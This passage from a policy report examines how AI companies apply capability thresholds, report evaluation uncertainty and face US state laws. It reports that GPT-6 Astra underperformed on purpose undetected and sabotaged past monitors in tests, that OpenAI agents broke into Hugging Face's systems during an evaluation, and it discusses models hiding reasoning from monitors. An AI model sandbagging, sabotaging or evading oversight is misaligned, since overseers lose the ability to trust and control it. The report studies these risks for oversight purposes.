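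Other parts of the policy became stricter. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the risks that remain despite its protections and whether the benefits justify those risks. In April 2026 it gave the trust the power to approve outside reviewers. In July, however, it narrowed access to the full internal report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

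Some of the older policy changes followed failures to comply. Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had omitted basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step. In one field, the tests weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy required, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. The revised policy extended the testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic argued that the short interval led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet calculate such a margin reliably. Both reasons are plausible, but the company was also relaxing rules it had just failed to meet.

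OpenAI's 2025 revision moved persuasion from the framework to other company policies. It also allowed OpenAI to adjust its safety requirements in response to competitors (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce any adjustment. Google DeepMind's revision that year added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework.

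### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. These protections were required for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had been able to rule out that any of its earlier models had crossed this threshold.

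One important piece of evidence was an uplift trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others with a Claude model whose safeguards were off. Specialists graded the plans. The average score was 25% with the internet alone, 42% with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4, which is about 2.5 times the internet-only score. Anthropic also considered knowledge tests and the views of expert red-teamers.

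Anthropic then had to infer what these scores meant for a real attack. The participants only wrote plans, and a good plan may still fail in the laboratory. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it did not find that the model had done so. It therefore applied the ASL-3 protections as a "precautionary and provisional" measure. It released Sonnet 4 at the same time under its ordinary protections. As its policy also required, Anthropic checked whether Opus 4 needed the next level of safeguards and concluded that it didn't.

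The ASL-3 protections covered deployment and security. For deployment, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers for a narrow set of weapons topics. It supported them with red-teaming, rewards for people who reported jailbreaks, and exemptions for trusted users. For security, it added controls to make the model's weights harder to steal.

Anthropic changed the security standard eight days before the release. The previous version already didn't require protection against the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic's change log shows that the new version extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people reaching an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through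 theft by one of a few employees. That reasoning is reasonable, but Anthropic made the change just before it had to meet the standard, so outsiders couldn't easily tell how much the deadline had influenced it.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web, run code and operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's models were already approaching the High biological threshold in June 2025, when it set out how it would strengthen its safeguards.

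OpenAI's evidence came mostly from tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. The agent answered long questions about the stages of making a biological threat and worked through problems with laboratory procedures, including virology questions with images. Outside specialists also assessed it. The tests don't measure whether a novice could use the agent's knowledge in a laboratory.

When OpenAI released the agent on July 17, 2025, it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but classified it as High as a precaution. Under the framework, that classification meant OpenAI needed safeguards before release. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added two stages of monitoring. A fast classifier flagged conversations about biology, and a second model checked whether the answers were dangerous. Users who kept asking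 for dangerous help could lose access.

Both companies accepted the burden of proof discussed in the previous section, applying safeguards when they were in doubt about the model. This was probably sensible, because the protections affected a small share of users and the possible loss was very large. But once a company has applied safeguards as a precaution, it has much less reason to find out whether the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI's material on GPT-5 uses the same wording about a lack of definitive evidence, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents. A year after the ChatGPT agent decision, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) still described the company as "treating" its models as High in biology.

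### GPT-6 Astra

In 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as having reached the Critical level for hacking as a precaution, and less than a month later it found that the model had reached that level. No earlier OpenAI model had done so.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before, based on several days of internal tests and experts' views. Critical capability calls for safeguards during development as well as before release, so the company stopped internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every internal use in which Astra could act through software tools.

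The danger had also become more concrete because OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an earlier hacking evaluation. Astra wasn't involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for its latest models. The largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. Companies seldom publish such figures, which are part of the cost C in the earlier calculation.

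OpenAI then gathered more evidence. *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws, all disclosed between June and August 2026, in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra far outperformed the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

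Experts also directed Astra to attack a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built one attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

This evidence is much closer to the threshold than the 2025 biology results were, because the flaws were real and the attacks worked. But one version of the threshold requires attacks "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", and the results OpenAI described came from a few products. OpenAI had to judge that success against these implied success against many others. Its conclusion is easier to trust because it went against the company's commercial interest.

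OpenAI also had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough, and on that question it had an incentive to favour release. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the surrounding systems in 56% of attempts when its safeguards were off, and Astra never did. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. It judged that these measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk and released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first warning.

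OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra could underperform on purpose without detection when testers told it to, and could sometimes carry out sabotage that OpenAI's monitors missed. The company still considered Astra better behaved than its predecessor. Six days after the release, it added a warning to the card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable. The framework sets no numerical limit on how many jailbreaks may succeed or how often monitors may fail, so outsiders couldn't check the decision against a fixed standard.

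In July, none of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models had reached the High level for AI self-improvement, which concerns how much a model speeds up AI research. In November, OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at that level and the related GPT-6.2 Sol below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Both models were rated Critical for hacking and High for biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used for each threshold from those run for information only. This helps a regulator see which results OpenAI counted, although OpenAI still decides which tests belong in each group.

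Outside testing of GPT-6.2 Astra changed its safeguards before release. SecureBio received access on October 26 and reported its first findings four days later. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), one early version, which had its biological classifiers turned off, rarely refused to help users evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused these requests all along, so the fix restored a second layer of protection. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model four days later.

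### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay its latest model by six weeks to develop protections. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic postponed the public release and limited its own employees' use of the model. Amodei said that without matching safeguards, criminals would be more likely to misuse the model, and the model would be more likely to take unauthorised actions such as hacking. He said the company might wait longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

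Amodei also said that Anthropic had previously delayed some releases because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough for more capable models, and had restricted one model internally while it improved its monitoring. It had given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, access to its models similar to that of employees. He said the company would also try waiting two weeks before using a new frontier model to train later ones.

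In Johnson's account, the delay was due to the state of the safeguards, and Amodei didn't attribute it to a newly crossed threshold. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has explicitly allowed the company to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. The delay is evidence that Anthropic will accept a commercial cost for safety without a binding rule. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do if a rival were about to overtake it, the situation that worried Anthropic when it rewrote the policy. Amodei suggested that the pause was meant to encourage other companies to support a broader halt, and that Anthropic wouldn't let competitors pass it without responding.

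### Should a threshold measure capability or risk?

All these decisions compare a model with a description of what it can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argued that such descriptions should be based on a decision about how much harm is acceptable and how likely it may be, because a capability is dangerous only because of the harm it might lead to. Other industries do this. US aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion flight-hours. In the UK, a nuclear plant is unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000.

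Koessler and colleagues proposed deriving capability thresholds from a limit of this kind. Analysts would trace the steps from a model's capabilities to the harm, estimate the probability of each step, and set the threshold at the level of capability where the total risk exceeds the limit. The same analysis would show which safeguards bring the risk back below the limit. The company would then mainly have to test each new model for the capability, which is easier than estimating the risk from scratch.

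Suppose, with invented figures, that a government allows a model to raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack by at most 0.1 percentage points. Analysts think that five groups a year will try, and that each has a 0.01% chance of success without AI. The model may then add about 0.1 / 5, or 0.02, percentage points to each group's chance, bringing it to 0.03%. The capability threshold is therefore a tripling of a group's chance of success.

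With 20 groups instead of five, the model could add only 0.005 percentage points to each group's chance, and the threshold would fall to an increase of 1.5 times. If plan scores tracked real success, a result like the one for Claude Opus 4, where plans scored 2.5 times as high, would be below the threshold for five groups but above the threshold for 20. Nobody knows how many groups would try, or how well plan scores predict real attacks.

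This uncertainty is the main objection to risk thresholds, and Koessler and colleagues accept it. They add that a company facing a numerical limit has a reason to produce low estimates. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but not basing any decision on a risk estimate alone. A limit set in advance still makes it harder for a company to decide, once a model is ready for sale, that its risk is acceptable. They also think governments have more right than companies to set the limit, because the public bears the risk.

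Later frameworks adopted some of this proposal's language but not its numbers. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no acceptable probability. Google DeepMind's thresholds refer to expected harm but don't specify how much is too much. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry call for a strong argument that users won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, but don't define how large an increase in risk would be significant. Anthropic also analyses overall risk in its Risk Reports, and its executives then decide case by case whether the benefits justify that risk.

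### How the frameworks score

In December 2025, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which grades the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They made 780 judgments, one for each company and criterion, and recorded a score, the supporting passages and their reasoning for each.

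Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54% if it matched the best existing framework on every criterion, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

| Area | Median score | Score if a company copied the best on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
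| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is largest in governance, even though companies can borrow established governance practices from other industries. The median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. The best possible score is lowest in risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The foundation Koessler and colleagues asked for was therefore still largely missing 18 months after their proposal.

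These scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they graded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Their criteria follow an earlier SaferAI proposal for how AI companies should manage risk, so a company with a different but sound approach could score badly. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework, which added regular risk analysis and removed the general promise to pause.

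The finding that companies leave themselves discretion depends less on how the graders weighted their criteria. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development, and often didn't make clear who had the final decision. Such wording lets a company respond sensibly to a danger it didn't foresee. It also makes enforcement harder in states such as California that can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, because an official would struggle to prove that a company had failed to act "as appropriate".

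## How is uncertainty reported to officials and the public?

Most officials learn about an evaluation from a few sentences in a system card or test report. The wording of those sentences can affect the decision, because accurate descriptions of the same result can support different conclusions. For example, the model discussed earlier failed all 20 attempts at a simulated cyberattack, but its true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 14%.

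| What the tester writes | What a hurried reader concludes | Decision it invites |
|---|---|---|
| "We found no evidence that the model can carry out the attack." | The model can't do it | Release without extra safeguards |
| "We cannot rule out that the model can carry out the attack." | The model may well be able to do it | Add safeguards as a precaution |
| "The model succeeded in none of 20 attempts. A true success rate as high as 14% would be consistent with this." | It depends how high a rate is tolerable | Choose a tolerable rate and, if necessary, test further |

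The first two versions leave out the number of attempts, so a reader can't tell how much testing was done. The third includes it, so an official who needs the rate to be below 10% can ask for nine more attempts. The third version is still incomplete because it doesn't describe the elicitation.

### What the usual phrases claim

The phrase "cannot rule out" describes the tester's evidence more than the model. A company can truthfully use it after alarming results or after very little testing, whether the probability is 2% or 60%. When OpenAI used the phrase about Astra's hacking ability in August 2026, it added that preliminary tests indicated "significant advancements", so readers at least knew that strong results had prompted it. OpenAI did not publish scores until September, when it changed the wording to "meets".

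A developer that says a model "meets" a capability threshold is reporting a finding, which requires demonstrating that the model can do what the threshold describes, while one that says it will "treat" the model as meeting the threshold is only announcing a policy. OpenAI's 2025 *ChatGPT agent System Card* says the company decided to "treat this launch as High capability" in biology. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one of a series of commentaries on system cards, reports that by November 2026 OpenAI had determined that its GPT-6.2 models "meet" the same threshold. Scores on the biology tests for that level had fallen slightly, so the latest results alone don't explain the change in wording.

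Anthropic's wording shifted in a similar way. In July, Anthropic said it would "treat" Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, its label for meaningful help with known chemical and biological weapons. In September, it wrote in the summary of its Mythos 5.1 card that the model "has" them. But Anthropic also said it was hard to be fully confident that Mythos 5.1 had passed the threshold, so an official who read only the summary would have mistaken a precautionary classification for a confirmed result.

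A finding of "no evidence" of a behavior is only as strong as the search behind it. Readers need to know what the testers looked for, how long they spent and whether they checked their method with a positive control. OpenAI reported that it had "not seen evidence" of GPT-6 Astra hiding its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and took this as a sign that the model's ability to evade monitoring may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. That inference holds only if OpenAI's methods would have caught hidden reasoning, which is hard to spot.

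Saying that a model is "below the threshold" is the strongest claim. It requires a clearly defined threshold, testing that brought out the model's best performance, and a result far enough from the threshold to allow for error. Anthropic has acknowledged that it lacks some of this for CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. In June, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September, it wrote "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 "falls short" of CB-2. These qualifications are useful warnings, but readers can't tell from them whether Anthropic had become more or less sure over the summer.

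Anthropic's finding on automated research shows how much wording can matter. The company decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the automated research threshold, which a doubled pace of AI progress can trigger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected to the decision and cited a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Faster research work may not speed up AI progress to the same degree. But when an outside estimate is this close to the threshold, "cannot rule out" seems to describe the evidence better than "does not cross".

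Government testers have tended to report results without drawing conclusions from them, which avoids overclaiming but leaves officials to make the inference. For example, UK AISI and CAISI called their work on Kimi K3 a preliminary assessment and reported that the model completed a network attack in one of ten attempts. Officials also have fewer such reports to use because CAISI has halted its public ones.

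### How likely is "unlikely"?

Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have dealt with the vagueness of probability words by giving them numbers. Their numbers differ:

| Term | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | US intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |

Suppose an official considers safeguards worthwhile whenever the chance that a model is above a threshold exceeds 5%, as in the earlier cost example. The official should require safeguards if an intelligence analyst says the model is "unlikely" to be above the threshold, but doesn't have enough information to decide if a climate scientist uses the same word.

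Both systems also separate the probability of an event from confidence in the evidence. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst who knows almost nothing about a model might also say 50%, but a single new test could change that estimate completely. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US intelligence directive that sets the scale, tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Anthropic's "with some uncertainty" could mean that Mythos 5.1 has a substantial chance of being over the threshold, or that the tests provided too little evidence to judge. An official would respond with safeguards in the first case and more testing in the second.

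Readers misjudge these words even when the words have official definitions. In a 1964 essay, the US intelligence official Sherman Kent described how his office had warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia in 1951. Kent had meant about a 65 percent chance. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

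In 2009, the psychologists David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked volunteers to interpret sentences from climate reports. The volunteers consistently read "very likely" as less probable than the scientists intended and "very unlikely" as more probable. A later study by Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in samples from 24 countries. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought readers closer to the intended meaning. An AI developer that had a numerical range in mind could easily do the same.

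Numbers also help when an argument has several steps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company was "very unlikely" to have missed severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour across the board. It gave four supporting claims. Experience with earlier models and the results of the alignment assessment each made such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately harmful training and a review of how the company had trained the models in question each made it "somewhat unlikely".

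Whether four weaker claims add up to "very unlikely" depends on how far they overlap. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader starts from even odds, that each "unlikely" claim would alone reduce the probability to 20%, and that each "somewhat unlikely" claim would reduce it to 30%. If the four are independent, their odds multiply:

(0.2/0.8)² × (0.3/0.7)² ≈ 0.011

The probability is about 1% if the four claims rest on separate evidence, but stays at about 20% if they all rest on the same evidence. Claims about one developer's models and training probably overlap, so the true figure would fall in between. Anthropic also listed ways the assessment could be wrong. For example, its models might have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes.

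The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, is the closest thing AI has to the climate panel's assessments. It makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *International AI safety report 2026*, and it describes several ways AI might develop by 2030, including a slowdown. Computer Weekly reported that some experts expect new work to offset job losses, while others expect employment and wages to fall significantly. Officials can learn from this kind of wording that experts disagree, but not how probable either outcome is. That may be the honest choice for long-range forecasts, where a precise figure could mislead, but it is less helpful to an official who must soon decide about a particular model.

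### What a reader needs to check a conclusion

A report can convey most of the uncertainty with five pieces of information: the number of attempts, how humans perform on the same test, how the testers elicited the model's abilities, which result would have changed the decision, and whether anyone involved disagreed.

SecureBio reported in December 2026 that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test over at least ten runs, compared with 21.6% for experts. It also explained that the score leaves out questions the model refused to answer. For example, a model that refuses 20 of 100 questions and gets 49 of the other 80 right scores about 61% on this measure but 49% on the whole test. The 61% figure is the better guide to what the model knows, while the 49% figure is the better guide to what a user would get from that version.

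SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had suggested ways to elicit the model's best performance, but that SecureBio had kept control of its own methods. The dates it gave imply that it had one week with the updated versions before its final report.

Reports of AI evaluations most often omit the result that would change the decision. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave detailed results from an exercise in which teams worked on difficult scientific problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. In a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Yet no team had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how new its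 ideas were. Anthropic concluded that the model remained below the CB-2 threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher number would have changed that conclusion. Without such a number, each new model can look like a small step from the last, and people must judge afterward whether the steps have added up to crossing the threshold.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, then turned requirements like these into a reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, the model's performance, the comparison with humans, and how the results were interpreted. Under the standard, developers should give an example question, identify the exact model version, state what would have falsified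 their conclusion and whether they fixed this in advance, describe any notable disagreement, and say how long they had to interpret the results before release. The standard covers question-based tests in chemistry and biology, but not uplift studies or expert red-teaming.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied a standard with 28 criteria to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some criteria are alternatives (for human or automated grading, for example), so a report needs to meet only 23. Sixteen of these were met at least partly by one or more of the reports, and eight of the 16 were met fully by at least one. No report met the other seven, which included giving example questions, full details of elicitation and the conditions that would have falsified the conclusion.

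The reports documented individual tests less fully than these combined figures suggest. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological threats. For their best-documented tests, the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 criteria and the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

Reed and colleagues also showed how missing details can mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one right answer. When SecureBio later ran its recommended version, which requires every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could hardly have explained this difference fully, since SecureBio published its recommended method after the o3 report came out. Google could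 more easily have avoided the gap in its Gemini 2.5 Pro report, which compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores, they found that the model beat experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

These three reports were among the most detailed of their time, and they came out before the standard existed. The study therefore measures ordinary good practice in spring 2025 and can't show whether developers have since complied. The study also shares authors with the standard. Reporting showed signs of improvement in late 2026. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a new test based on 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. OpenAI labelled the test exploratory, so readers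 can see both how small it is and how little weight the company put on it.

A complete report can still describe a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues stress that they grade the reporting, not the evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which presents a system for scoring how complete published results are, gives the same warning. In that system, notes on whether a model had seen the questions in training don't affect the score.

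Readers also need to know which version of a system card they are reading. OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card on three dates in its first month. Among other changes, it corrected health scores from a misconfigured test and removed a comparison chart it considered confusing. A decision that cites such a card should give the version's date.

### Outside reviews and redactions

Some evidence is too sensitive to publish because an exact account of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone build it. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave such details out of the report but show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's confirmation in the report. Without this confirmation, readers can't tell whether a developer omitted details to protect the public or itself.

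METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 taking actions on their own that contribute to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". METR saw drafts with and without the redactions and agreed with the claim. For the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed a February version and a revised March version, explained the differences between its two reviews, and summarised what Anthropic had redacted. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, with some places where more analysis would help.

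The next review was less favourable. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. METR (2026) again published an original and an updated review in May, after learning what changes Anthropic planned. Even in the updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". METR was judging Anthropic's argument, so the risk may still have been very low, but officials who relied on Anthropic's wording would have been accepting a claim that an informed reviewer thought unproven.

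Such a review starts from the developer's own case, so it can miss a danger the developer never considered. METR tried a broader approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers. METR tested internal models and built its own argument. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposted METR's summary, each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the text. Because a company could have used this arrangement to hide damaging facts, METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. This lets readers who trust METR rely on the conclusions without seeing the evidence.

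These outside reviews depend on companies agreeing to or requesting them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. The August report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, but this can't replace an independent review because the assessment is about Claude models.

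## What do US state laws require companies to do with the results?

Three US states have passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to have safety frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later, and Illinois's SB 315 phases in its requirements during 2027 and 2028. Each law requires the companies it covers to write their own thresholds, publish them and act on them. None of the laws sets a test score that a model must stay below or forbids a company to release a dangerous model. If a company breaks its own framework, or misleads the public about following it, the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty.

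*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that SB 53 does not set a standard for how strict a company's framework must be, but requires the company to follow the framework it writes. The legal effect of a test result therefore depends mostly on a document that the company wrote and can revise.

California settled on this design after stricter ones failed. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). An early version of SB 53 also included independent audits, starting in 2030, and applied to companies with revenue above $100 million. Legislators dropped the audits and raised the revenue threshold to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according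 to a California State Assembly analysis.

### Which companies and which harms

New York and Illinois started from the text of California's SB 53. New York's governor signed an amended RAISE Act in March 2026, and it closely follows SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois enacted its law in July, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model emerging among the states.

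All three laws use a compute threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model whose original training took 8 × 10^25 operations therefore becomes a "frontier model" once its developer adds 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning.

The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that trains an equally large model must publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses, and must report serious incidents. It doesn't have to publish a framework or any test results, even if the model has dangerous abilities. In New York and Illinois, the penalty clauses for these duties name only large developers.

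The laws concern "catastrophic risk". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must do one of three things:

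- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

This definition sets a figure for severity but not for probability, so it supplies only half of the risk threshold that Koessler and colleagues proposed. Each company must decide how likely a catastrophe has to be before the risk is "material". The second item also leaves out cyberattacks that people closely direct with a model's help. A company whose framework promises protections against those attacks could argue that the law does not enforce that promise.

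New York and Illinois laws exclude the risk from information that is already public in a similar form, unless the source is another AI model of this general kind, so some uplift studies are more useful in a legal argument than others. Hong and colleagues' comparison with internet search bears directly on the exclusion, but Reflection's comparison of Beam with Kimi K3 doesn't, because a developer can't use a rival's model to show that information was already available.

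### What companies must publish and report

When a large developer releases a frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can include these summaries in a system card.

Because the laws require only summaries, a company can leave out most of what readers need to check its conclusion. New York's law doesn't require companies to report the number of attempts, the elicitation methods or the result that would have changed the decision. Illinois adds only that the summaries must be machine-readable, to make claims about models easier to verify. New York has the most scope to require more disclosure. Its law requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" its thresholds, while California and Illinois require a description of how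 the company "approaches" them. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also write rules and consider further reporting requirements.

A company doesn't have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally, because the duty begins when it makes the model available to others. The laws partly fill this gap with confidential reports. In New York and Illinois, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. When OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, the model was still in internal use. If OpenAI hadn't announced this conclusion, a state receiving quarterly summaries could have waited weeks to learn of it.

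An alarming test result isn't enough to trigger an incident report under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The act lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two cover deaths or injuries, either after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights or after the developer loses control of the model. The third covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens during a test designed to elicit it.

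New York uses the same list. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might not qualify, because an intrusion that injures nobody and causes limited damage counts only if the model also deceived its developer in this way.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | 2027 for registration, release reports and incident reports; 2028 for frameworks and audits |
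| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |

Only the attorney general can seek these penalties in New York and Illinois, since neither law lets private citizens sue. For a company that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share. The fines alone are unlikely to change a decision about a major release. Customers and investors might care more about a public finding that a company broke its safety promises.

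### How the same score creates different duties

Alder and Birch are two invented companies, both large enough for the laws to apply. Each tests a new model ten times on the same simulated company network, and each model takes over the network in four of the ten tests.

Alder's framework sets its threshold at three successes in ten. Before releasing a model that reaches it, Alder must commission an outside jailbreak test and limit advanced hacking features to vetted customers. Birch's threshold is the ability to attack "well-defended organisations" without human help. The simulated network had no defenders, so Birch concludes that its model hasn't reached the threshold.

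If both companies release their models to everyone without further safeguards, Alder has broken its framework and could face a penalty. Birch has probably complied, as long as it publishes a summary of the result, even though its model may be just as dangerous as Alder's.

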